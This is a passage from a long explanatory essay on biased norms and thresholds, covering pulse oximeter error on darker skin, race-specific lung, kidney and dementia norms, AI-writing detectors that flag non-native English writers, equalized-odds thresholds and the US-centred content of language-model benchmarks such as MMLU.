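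All three studies relied on existing hospital records, which list race but not skin tone, and the reading and the blood sample in those records may be ten minutes apart. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* used graded skin colour for 579 patients at one hospital and found no clinically significant link between skin colour and error. Average errors differed by less than one point between grades. But those averages cover all readings, and the table above shows how much a one-point bias can matter near a threshold.

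The strongest evidence comes from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), which measured skin tone with an instrument. The study tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID patients for use at home, using 11,018 pairs of readings and blood measurements from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true saturation, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin. But they missed low oxygen much more often on dark skin. When true saturation was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin were above 94%, depending on the model, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. Each model's rate on dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times its rate on light skin.

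The same bias meant fewer false alarms for people with darker skin. All five devices also read too low when saturation was high, so readings could then be more accurate for darker skin. Martin and colleagues object to the simple claim that oximeters work worse on dark skin, and their objection is fair as far as overall accuracy goes. But an oximeter is least reliable for patients with darker skin when they most need it. The patients in this study were critically ill, and poor circulation makes the bias worse, so the gaps may be smaller among people at home.

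The extent of the resulting harm is less certain. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on their outcomes is insufficient. Patients with occult hypoxaemia do fare worse, but this could partly be because sicker patients are more likely to have it. *Path-Specific Effects for Pulse-Oximetry Guided Decisions in Critical Care* notes that most research has shown statistical links without a causal analysis.

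### The FDA's unfinished rules

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much tougher test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements. At least a quarter of the volunteers should fall into each of three groups, from light to dark, based on the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale. The difference in bias between any two groups should be below 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

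Manufacturers would have to show with 95% confidence that the difference is below the limit. The National Physical Laboratory's definition of an equitable face search had no such requirement.

The limit looks too generous. Martin and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is the top of the range they observed, and that range already came with large differences in missed patients. The confidence requirement makes the rule somewhat stricter, because a device with a measured difference of 1.4 points would probably fail. But a device with a true difference of 1 point could pass, and a 1-point difference nearly doubles the share of patients missed in the example above.

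*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters against the FDA's 2013 limit on overall error and the newer criteria that the study's researchers expected from the FDA. With groups of 24 volunteers, 22 devices met the 2013 limit and only one met the expected criteria. More passed with larger groups, so the single pass partly reflects the small sample. Of the 34 devices, 18 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were in the group. Only 11 read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the full range, which suggests that the bias comes from design and calibration choices that manufacturers can change.

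Even the new test would use healthy volunteers, while hospitals use oximeters on very sick patients. The FDA briefing cites a clinical study in which the racial disparity appeared when the pulse signal was weak, as it often is in patients with poor circulation, so tests on healthy people may detect little of it. The briefing also notes that no oximeter on the US market is cleared to diagnose low oxygen, although doctors routinely use them to detect it.

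The proposal is still a draft and would not be binding even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the final version was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which the FDA will publish if resources permit. The 2013 guidance remains in place until the proposal is final.

### What happens when a model uses the readings

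Hospital software takes oximeter readings as input, so a bias in the device can become a bias in the model. To isolate this effect, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, trained pairs of models on the same patients with the same settings. One model in each pair received the oximeter reading, and the other received the oxygen saturation from a blood sample taken at nearly the same time. The data contained 163,396 pairs of measurements from 34,252 intensive care patients.

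When the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model using blood values identified 63% of the cases in which the patient later died in hospital, while the model using oximeter values identified 59%. The high readings made patients look healthier than they were, which would mislead a doctor too. The difference between the models was not statistically significant for Black patients as a group, even though they had occult hypoxaemia more often than white patients (3.8% against 2.8%). So few were affected that an average over all Black patients would dilute the effect, and the models also used many other measurements. The experiment therefore shows that wrong readings make predictions worse, but it doesn't establish a racial gap in those predictions.

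Vital signs can reveal a patient's recorded race even when race is left out of the data. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether an intensive care patient was recorded as Black or white, using patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Given one patient from each group, a model using heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings correctly identified which was which 72% of the time. With oxygen values from arterial blood instead, the figure was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model built for another purpose could pick up the same signal without anyone intending it, though the study doesn't show that any hospital's model has done so.

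Scores with fixed rules have the same weakness. Sleep clinics often grade sleep apnoea by counting the pauses in breathing that come with a large enough drop in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which oxygen-based scoring detected about 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. An oximeter that understates the drops would produce this result. A Black patient could then be placed in a milder category than a white patient with the same breathing.

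Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' oximeter readings is a poor correction. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters read 2.6 points too high on average for Black patients and 1.7 points too high for patients overall, but that the racial gap grew as the readings fell.

### Detectors of AI writing

An oximeter reading can be checked against a blood sample. AI-writing detectors have no comparable check, so a teacher who suspects an essay usually has only the detector's score and the student's word.

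Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* words the probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their output has low perplexity, and the detectors treated low values as a sign of machine writing. Their norm for human writing was in effect a minimum level of unpredictability. People who write in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use constructions they are sure of, which makes their prose more predictable and therefore more likely to be flagged.

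Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them. A teacher who tried several detectors until one flagged an essay could have accused almost any of the TOEFL writers. Liang gives the full figures in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

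The two sets of essays also differed in the writers' ages and the task, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that language background was the cause. A second experiment supports that explanation. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the words in the American essays had the opposite effect. The detectors were thus more likely to clear a TOEFL essay polished with AI than one the student had written alone. They were also easy to fool, since asking ChatGPT to make its own college application essays more literary cut the highest detection rate from 100% to 13%.

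These results describe detectors from early 2023. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities and was not among the seven, reported later that year that on texts of at least 300 words it wrongly flagged 1.4% of English learners' work and 1.3% of native speakers'. It found a larger gap on shorter texts. Newer detectors such as Pangram rely less on perplexity. Pangram trains a classifier on human texts paired with machine-written versions of them, so plain human prose can appear among its human examples.

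Independent testing supports at least part of this. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one across several genres and lengths of text. The commercial detectors did better, and Pangram had error rates near zero, so it would be wrong to cite the 61% as describing the best current tools. But the paper's main results are broken down by type of text, not by the writer's first language, so they don't show whether non-native writers still fare worse. Even at Turnitin's own rate of 1.4%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays by English learners would wrongly flag about 140.

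### Disabled people and the edge of the distribution

The non-native writers in these tests resemble the lower-scoring group in the first table, since their prose differs from the norm in the same direction. Disabled people are often more like the varied group. A blind person, a person who stutters and a person with a tremor differ from the norm in different ways, so they have no shared pattern that a developer could add to the data.

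Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, pictures people's needs as a cloud of points, dense at the centre and sparse at the edge. She argues that a model predicts people at the centre well because they resemble each other. It does worst for people at the edge, who differ from the centre and from one another, because it learns from the most common patterns. More data may not help, because most of it comes from the centre.

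In her best-known example, she tested models meant to guide self-driving cars through intersections on footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After the developers trained them on more images of wheelchair users, the models gave the same result with greater confidence. The added wheelchairs probably moved mostly forwards, which would have made the models more confident that the friend was leaving the car's path. This is an anecdote with no published error rates, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show how a dataset could include wheelchair users and still leave out people who move as her friend does.

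Research on speech recognition for people who stutter suggests a more hopeful picture. Voice assistants treat a long enough pause as the end of speech, which suits fluent speakers but interrupts people who stutter. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea and colleagues at Apple (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter, many of whom reported that assistants cut them off or misunderstood them. They then recorded 91 people who stutter. By adjusting the pause detection and speech decoding and removing repetitions from the transcripts, they reduced cut-offs by 79% and lowered the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%. Testing the system on people who stutter and changing its settings removed most of the problem for this group, although Treviranus is right that a general increase in data may do little for people at the edge.

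The evidence on exam proctoring is weaker. Proctoring software monitors students through a webcam and flags behaviour it treats as suspicious, such as looking away from the screen, moving or leaving the room. Lydia X. Z. Brown of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, argued in *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students* (2020) that these rules penalise students with tics, unusual eye movements or conditions that require frequent toilet breaks. The argument is plausible given what the software flags, but it is based on students' accounts and the rules. Measuring the false positive rate for disabled students would require a test that recruited them.

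A disputed case raises a similar concern about video hiring tests. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for a promotion after a video interview on the platform HireVue. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and feedback advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue denied the allegations and said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. HireVue had already stopped analysing applicants' faces, but software that scores speech still has to transcribe it first, and transcription errors could lower an applicant's score.

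The norm is unusually easy to see in airport body scanners. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2018), Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who is trans and nonbinary, described how a US security officer had to choose a male or female setting before each scan. The scanner then marked anything that differed from the chosen body type, so either choice could lead to a search for Costanza-Chock. Prostheses and ostomy bags can trigger the same alarm. In 2022 the Transportation Security Administration announced new software that would replace the two norms with one and remove the officer's choice, though a traveller with a prosthesis would still differ from that single norm.

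Treviranus has proposed changing the data instead, by removing most of the repeated examples from the crowded centre so that a model has to learn from the whole spread. This would give unusual people more influence on the model, but it would probably also make the model somewhat less accurate for everybody else. Like reweighting, it can't add people whom nobody recorded, so it could have helped her friend only if her friend was already in the footage.

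## Should a group have its own norm or threshold?

When a group scores lower than the reference population, a single norm flags more of its healthy members. A separate norm avoids this. But if the group scores lower because of poverty, polluted air or poor medical care, a separate norm treats the resulting damage as normal.

In the earlier example of a test with a cut-off of 70, a separate norm would lower the cut-off to 62 for the group that averaged 92 instead of 100. Suppose, though, that the group's healthy members average 97 and untreated illness explains the other five points of the gap. The right cut-off would then be 67, so the single norm would be three points too strict and the separate norm five points too lenient.

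### Lung function

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value predicted for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex, height and, until recently, often race. Suppose a patient blows out 3.0 litres, and the doctor treats anything below 80% of the predicted value as impaired. If the prediction is 3.9 litres, the patient is at 77% and counts as impaired. If the prediction for the patient's race is 3.4 litres, the same result is at 88% and counts as normal.

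The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group whose equations are widely used, published race-specific equations in 2012 and a race-neutral one in 2022. The American Thoracic Society recommended the neutral equation in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that this equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones, and is neutral only in the sense that nobody selects an equation by race. An average changes the results for people on both sides of it. The table adds a shared norm of 3.65 litres, halfway between the two groups' norms.

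| Measured volume | Norm of 3.4 litres | Shared norm of 3.65 litres | Norm of 3.9 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 litres | 82%, normal | 77%, impaired | 72%, impaired |
| 3.0 litres | 88%, normal | 82%, normal | 77%, impaired |

Switching to the shared norm reclassifies a patient with 2.8 litres, whose old norm was 3.4, as impaired, and a patient with 3.0 litres, whose old norm was 3.9, as normal.

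Researchers estimated in 2024 that the real switch would add or remove a finding of impaired breathing for about 12.5 million of the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete the test. The next table shows the net changes for Black and White people. The first row covers low lung volumes without blocked airways, a finding that often leads to more tests, and the second covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

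| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lungs too weak for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, but they show that the same change can help a Black veteran who claims a pension and hurt a Black applicant to a fire department. In one experiment, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients. This effect is harder to classify as a gain or a loss, because some patients might miss a cure while others might avoid an operation their lungs could not tolerate.

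Neither set of equations predicts illness better overall. If one person later died and another did not, the two sets were about equally likely to give the person who died the worse score. That likelihood differed by at most about one percentage point for every outcome in the study, including symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths. But this measure averages over all possible cut-offs. At the usual cut-off, the neutral equation correctly flagged more Black people who had these outcomes and wrongly flagged more who did not, while it flagged fewer White people in both categories. Changing the norm therefore works much like moving the threshold in a police face search.

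The case against race-specific norms is that the "healthy" people used to set them may not have been equally healthy. If Black non-smokers in the reference sample had breathed dirtier air, their reduced lung volumes would have become the standard for other Black patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* offers some support. At one medical centre, Black patients whom the race-neutral equation reclassified from normal to abnormal later followed a similar course to Black patients classified as abnormal by both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled those classified as normal by both. This evidence is relevant because the later course of a patient's lungs doesn't depend on which norm the doctor used. But people who have repeated lung tests probably have more lung disease than the general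 public, so the result may not hold for healthy job applicants.

### Kidney function

The dispute about kidneys concerns a formula that estimates how well they filter blood. Its main input is creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* reports that earlier studies had found more creatinine, on average, in Black participants than in other people with the same measured kidney function. The older formulas therefore raised Black patients' estimates, by about 16% to 21% according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026).

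That increase mattered because US patients who are not on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race term got 20.9 after a 16% increase, so they had to get sicker before their waiting time began.

Simply deleting the race term creates a different error. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that without changes to the other terms, the formula underestimates Black adults' kidney function by more. In 2021, researchers refitted the formula without race, and a US task force recommended the refitted version for all laboratories. It tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it slightly in everyone else. It also lowers the estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million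 to 26.9 million.

Kidney specialists still disagree about the trade-off in removing race from the equations that estimate kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that one research team found similar agreement with measured kidney function after refitting, while another found more bias and less accuracy without race. According to *Cystatin C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 formula but left out the adjustment for Black patients. A Black patient can therefore get different results in the US and Europe.

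The US also tried to undo past harm. In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the waiting lists, banned formulas that include race. From January 2023, hospitals had to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, according to the national transplant registry (SRTR, 2024). HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports on a study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes around the same time may have contributed.

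The correction missed many people because it required old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital lacked the necessary records. Patients who had seen a doctor least often before their kidneys failed were presumably the least likely to have those records.

### Dementia tests in American football

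The National Football League agreed to pay retired players for brain injuries in a settlement worth about $1 billion. To qualify for a dementia award, a player had to score far enough below the norm on tests of memory and thinking. The scoring could use a lower norm for Black players, as a rough proxy for social background. When it did, a Black retiree needed a worse score than a White retiree to get the same award.

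Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020, and the NFL agreed the next year to stop using race norms. WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports that in the first results, 61 of the 646 Black men whose tests the administrators rescored now counted as having early to moderate dementia, with average awards above $600,000. Nearly 250 more had milder dementia and qualified for up to $35,000 in tests and treatment. The 646 men had the best chance of success because they had already met the other criteria, so the share of all Black retirees who would qualify is probably well below half.

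A separate set of NFL disability plans used similar adjustments. The plans, which deny wrongdoing, will rescore non-white players' tests going back to 2012 under a deal described in Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026). A judge gave the deal preliminary approval in June 2026 and set a final hearing for September, according to Beasley Allen (2026), one of the players' law firms.

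The norms had a defensible origin. *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress pathways* argues that without some allowance for group differences, doctors can wrongly diagnose Black Americans as impaired. Someone falsely diagnosed with dementia can lose a job, a driving licence or control of their money, so a clinic has good reason to avoid that error. In the settlement, however, a missed diagnosis cost the player an award, so the league was using a norm meant to protect patients from false diagnoses in a setting where missed ones did players more harm.

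### Equalized odds

A norm affects error rates as a side effect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, instead choose thresholds specifically to make the error rates equal. With *Y* = 1 for a default and *G* for the applicant's group, as before, let *D* = 1 if the lender approves the applicant. Equalized odds requires

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *b*) for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

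In other words, people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would default. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, covers only those who would repay. The method leaves the model alone and changes what happens to its scores:

1. For each group, try every threshold and record the share of repayers and the share of defaulters that the lender would approve.
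2. Add the results that the lender could get by choosing at random between two thresholds.
3. Keep only the pairs of approval rates that are achievable in every group.
4. Pick the pair with the lowest cost, given what the lender loses on a default and on refusing a good customer.
5. Give each group the threshold, or the random mix of two thresholds, that produces this pair.

The random step is there because a score may predict repayment better for one group than for the other. Suppose the lender can do no better for group B than to approve 68% of repayers and 28% of defaulters. For group A, a strict threshold approves 60% of repayers and only 10% of defaulters. To match B, the lender can apply the strict threshold to 80% of A's applicants and approve the other 20% whatever their score. It then approves 0.8 × 60 + 20 = 68% of A's repayers and 0.8 × 10 + 20 = 28% of its defaulters. The rates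 are equal, but only because the lender ignored the scores of 20% of A's applicants. Equal opportunity avoids this, because one fixed threshold per group is enough to match the approval rates of repayers.

Hardt and colleagues calculated a lender's profit under each rule, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for applicants in four racial groups. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the applicant has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The table gives the profit under each rule as a share of the maximum.

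| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate in every group | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Equal opportunity removed that gap but cost the lender about 7% of its profit. Equalized odds cost almost 20%, because it requires decisions for every group to be as inaccurate as those for the group whose repayment is hardest to predict. It also made loans slightly harder to get for applicants of every race who would have repaid.

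Hardt and colleagues defend the cost to the lender as an incentive. When a score predicts badly for a minority, good borrowers in that minority are normally refused loans. Under their rules the lender loses money instead, and it can reduce its losses by collecting better data. This is a good argument if the lender can find such data. If it can't, it may leave the market or raise its prices. It is also doubtful that approving more people who will default helps them.

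A second objection is that two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race or, with a random threshold, because of luck. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) builds on the method to address fairness between individuals as well as groups. The lender also has to know each applicant's group, and many lenders don't.

Hardt and colleagues themselves show that a test using only scores, outcomes and group labels can't always distinguish between scenarios that most people would judge differently. In one of their scenarios, a score relies on race or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In another, the score relies only on wealth, which differs between races and directly affects repayment. The scores, outcomes and group labels can have exactly the same statistics in both. Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment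 only when better features and data are no longer an option.

### Job tests and the law

In the US, employers can't use group-specific thresholds on job tests. In 1981, the US Employment Service began to rank people who took its General Aptitude Test Battery against others in their own racial or ethnic group. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test-takers got the same reported score as a White applicant who did better than 70% of White test-takers.

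A committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1989 that giving a group its own norm was scientifically justified, because a test that predicts job performance only modestly rejects capable minority workers more often than capable majority workers. To see why, suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, that a given score predicts the same performance in groups A and B, and that B averages one standard deviation lower than A on the test. The pass mark is A's average score, and "capable" means performing above A's average on the job.

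| | Group A | Group B, same pass mark | Group B, own pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants who pass | 60% | 23% | 62% |
| Passing applicants who are capable | 60% | 56% | 47% |

With one pass mark, a pass means almost the same thing in both groups, but capable members of B are much less likely to pass than capable members of A. Separate pass marks fix this, but a pass then means something different in each group. The COMPAS dispute is about the same trade-off, and each side can cite a different row of the table.

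Opponents objected to more than the second row. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) argued that race-norming attributed score gaps to race alone instead of to poor education and limited opportunity. JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race-Norming* (1991) reported that the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, thought the practice implied that minority applicants could not compete with everyone else.

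Congress sided with the opponents in Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of job tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act also strengthened lawsuits over "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without a sufficient business reason. An employer whose test screens out many Black applicants may therefore be sued, but can't change their scores in response. It has to show that the test is necessary for the job or choose another test for everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also ruled against a city that discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. Justice Kennedy cited the 1991 ban in support, according to the National Association of Scholars' *The Score*.

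The 1991 ban covers only employment. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants differently by race, so race-specific credit thresholds would probably be illegal too. Medicine has no equally clear ban, but regulators have also moved to limit the use of race. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act told health care providers to look for decision tools that use race and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A 2026 rule on transplants states that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race", as quoted in *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant By Race Policy* (2026), a report in the conservative magazine The Federalist. The backdated waiting times seem to conflict with that principle, since only candidates registered as Black can get them. They may still be compatible with the rule, because they are part of the OPTN framework it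 relies on.

European Union law also starts from equal treatment of individuals. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct racial discrimination in employment and in access to goods and services, with narrow exceptions that include positive action to make up for disadvantage. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when reliable statistics supported the difference. In hiring cases, the court has accepted preferences for women only when candidates are about equally qualified and each gets an individual assessment. An automatic lower pass mark for one group would probably fail that test. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict safeguards. This makes unequal error rates easier to find,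 but it does not give developers general permission to set a threshold for each group.

### When is a separate norm justified?

Separate norms are easiest to justify when a difference between groups is harmless and outcomes confirm that it is. For example, the 2021 kidney formula still has different terms for men and women. This has caused far less controversy, since men on average have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. A doctor who used the same terms for everyone would misjudge many patients.

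Race is a much weaker guide to the body. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* notes that the Black patients at one clinic included both immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean and people whose families had long lived in the US. Using a single norm for all of them assumes a similarity that nobody has shown. Because race also correlates with poverty and pollution, a race-specific norm is especially likely to hide preventable harm. Anyone who wants a separate norm should therefore have to justify it with evidence about outcomes, not another comparison of average scores. But dropping race doesn't make the remaining norm correct, as the kidney formula shows.

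Evaluators can often measure the relevant cause directly instead of using a group as a proxy. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, indicates kidney function without the racial difference seen in creatinine. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that a formula combining the two agrees better with measured kidney function and has less bias between racial groups. However, the cystatin C test costs more, and fewer laboratories offer it. For football players, the relevant cause is decline, which a league could measure by testing each player at the start of his career and again later. A man whose score falls from 110 to 80 has lost two standard deviations, but he would still pass under any population norm with a cut-off of 70.

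When the instrument is at fault, as with the pulse oximeter, a better device helps more than correcting the readings by race. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues prefer better data to adjusted thresholds.

When no better measurement exists, a doctor can treat a result as uncertain if it is normal under one norm and abnormal under another. In the lung example, this applies to everyone between 2.72 and 3.12 litres, who would be normal under the 3.4-litre norm but not under the 3.9-litre one. Those patients could have a scan or a test of how well oxygen passes into the blood before anyone labels them. The 12.5 million Americans whose findings depend on the choice of equation are about 5% of those who can take the test, so the extra work would be considerable but not unreasonable. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* similarly criticises the use of race norms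 in a rigid algorithm without clinical judgment. But judgment is also risky, because a doctor who believes that Black patients naturally have smaller lungs could apply the old norm without writing it down.

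## Whom do language model benchmarks represent?

People in nearly every country use language models, but the tests used to rank them come mostly from the United States and are mostly in English. A high score may therefore indicate little about how well a model works for someone in Lagos or Tallinn.

### From a set of questions to a general claim

MMLU, one of the most widely used knowledge benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics and law. The questions come from English-language sources. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right, so a country affects the score in proportion to the number of questions about it. For another benchmark, SQuAD, crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, while Natural Questions uses people's Google searches.

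Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe how benchmark scores came to be treated as measures of general abilities. The shared tests of the 1980s covered narrow practical tasks, such as transcribing speech, so the meaning of a good result was fairly clear. Later benchmarks were said to measure "general-purpose language understanding", but their makers had mostly assembled whatever tasks were easily available. Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure a general ability.

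A pollster can generalise from a thousand people to a country because the sample comes from a defined population, but nobody defined the population of questions that MMLU was meant to sample. This problem is common. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which relied on a contested definition of the ability they tested or on no definition at all. Few buyers or readers of press releases know what the questions behind a score were about.

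### Who makes the tests?

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviews the papers that introduced 30 popular benchmarks. These were ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, not tests built to detect bias. All but one of the benchmarks were only in English, and just 12 of the papers specified the benchmark's language. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the papers.

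Little is known about the people who wrote or labelled the questions. Half of the benchmarks used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 29 papers that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them, and none reported the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. The few that named a country or region named only the US, Canada or North America.

No team had set out to make a more socially representative test, and only one paper reported any measures against skewed representation. This was presumably the WinoGrande paper, which checked models trained on its data for gender bias. Two others acknowledged a problem without fixing it. The QuAC paper warned of a possible bias towards famous men, and the paper on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, noted that the question writers tended to call scientists "he".

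Kraft and colleagues then matched the people and places in 20 of the datasets to Wikidata, a public database. Every benchmark based on Wikipedia mentioned far more men than women. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, had 179 questions with words such as "he" or "man" and 49 with words such as "she" or "woman".

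Some of these skews probably matter more than others. An arithmetic problem about a man buying apples is no harder when a woman buys them, so the pronoun is unlikely to change many scores. But a model has to know about a place to answer factual questions about it, so a developer who wants a higher score on BoolQ gains far more from American facts than from Kenyan ones. The study can't show that the makers' backgrounds caused the skews, because so few papers described the people involved.

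### How much of MMLU is Western?

The matching method yielded little on MMLU, so people had to read the questions. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators read each question and tagged it if answering required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. A tag counted if at least half of them applied it. By this definition, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive.

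Of the questions with a culture tag, 86.5% were tagged as Western, and about three quarters of those required knowledge of the United States. Of the questions with a region tag, 64.5% required knowledge of North America and 20.4% of Europe. African culture had 1.1% of the culture tags, or about four of the 2,850 questions, so a model could get all four wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points from its score.

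Some of the 28% of questions labeled culturally sensitive are debatable cases. More than 80% of the philosophy questions got this label, though students in Seoul read many of the same philosophers as students in Boston. Clearer cases include US law, US history, and Moral Scenarios, a subject whose instructions are to apply American moral standards.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, first on the whole sample and then separately on the culture-bound and culture-free questions. The table shows how much each of the separate rankings differed from the whole-sample ranking, on average across languages.

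| | Culture-free questions | Culture-bound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 2,058 | 792 |
| Models that changed rank | 3.4 of 14 | 5.7 of 14 |
| Total places moved | 3.7 | 7.3 |

On the culture-bound questions, models moved about half a place in the rankings on average, but some moved much further, by up to five places in Malagasy.

Culture may not explain even this difference. The culture-free questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking necessarily resembles the overall one. Scores on the culture-bound questions are also noisier because there are fewer of them. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is 1.7 points on the 792 culture-bound questions and 1.1 on the 2,058 culture-free ones. The subjects differ too, with science, technology and mathematics supplying 45% of the culture-free questions but only 3% of the culture-bound ones, most of which come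 from the humanities. A model that is good at history and bad at algebra would therefore rank higher on the culture-bound questions, regardless of which culture's history they covered.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, found much less movement when they compared the two kinds of question directly. They tested 29 models on MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. If a share *d* of all pairs of models appear in opposite orders in two rankings, and there are no ties, then

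τ = 1 − 2*d*.

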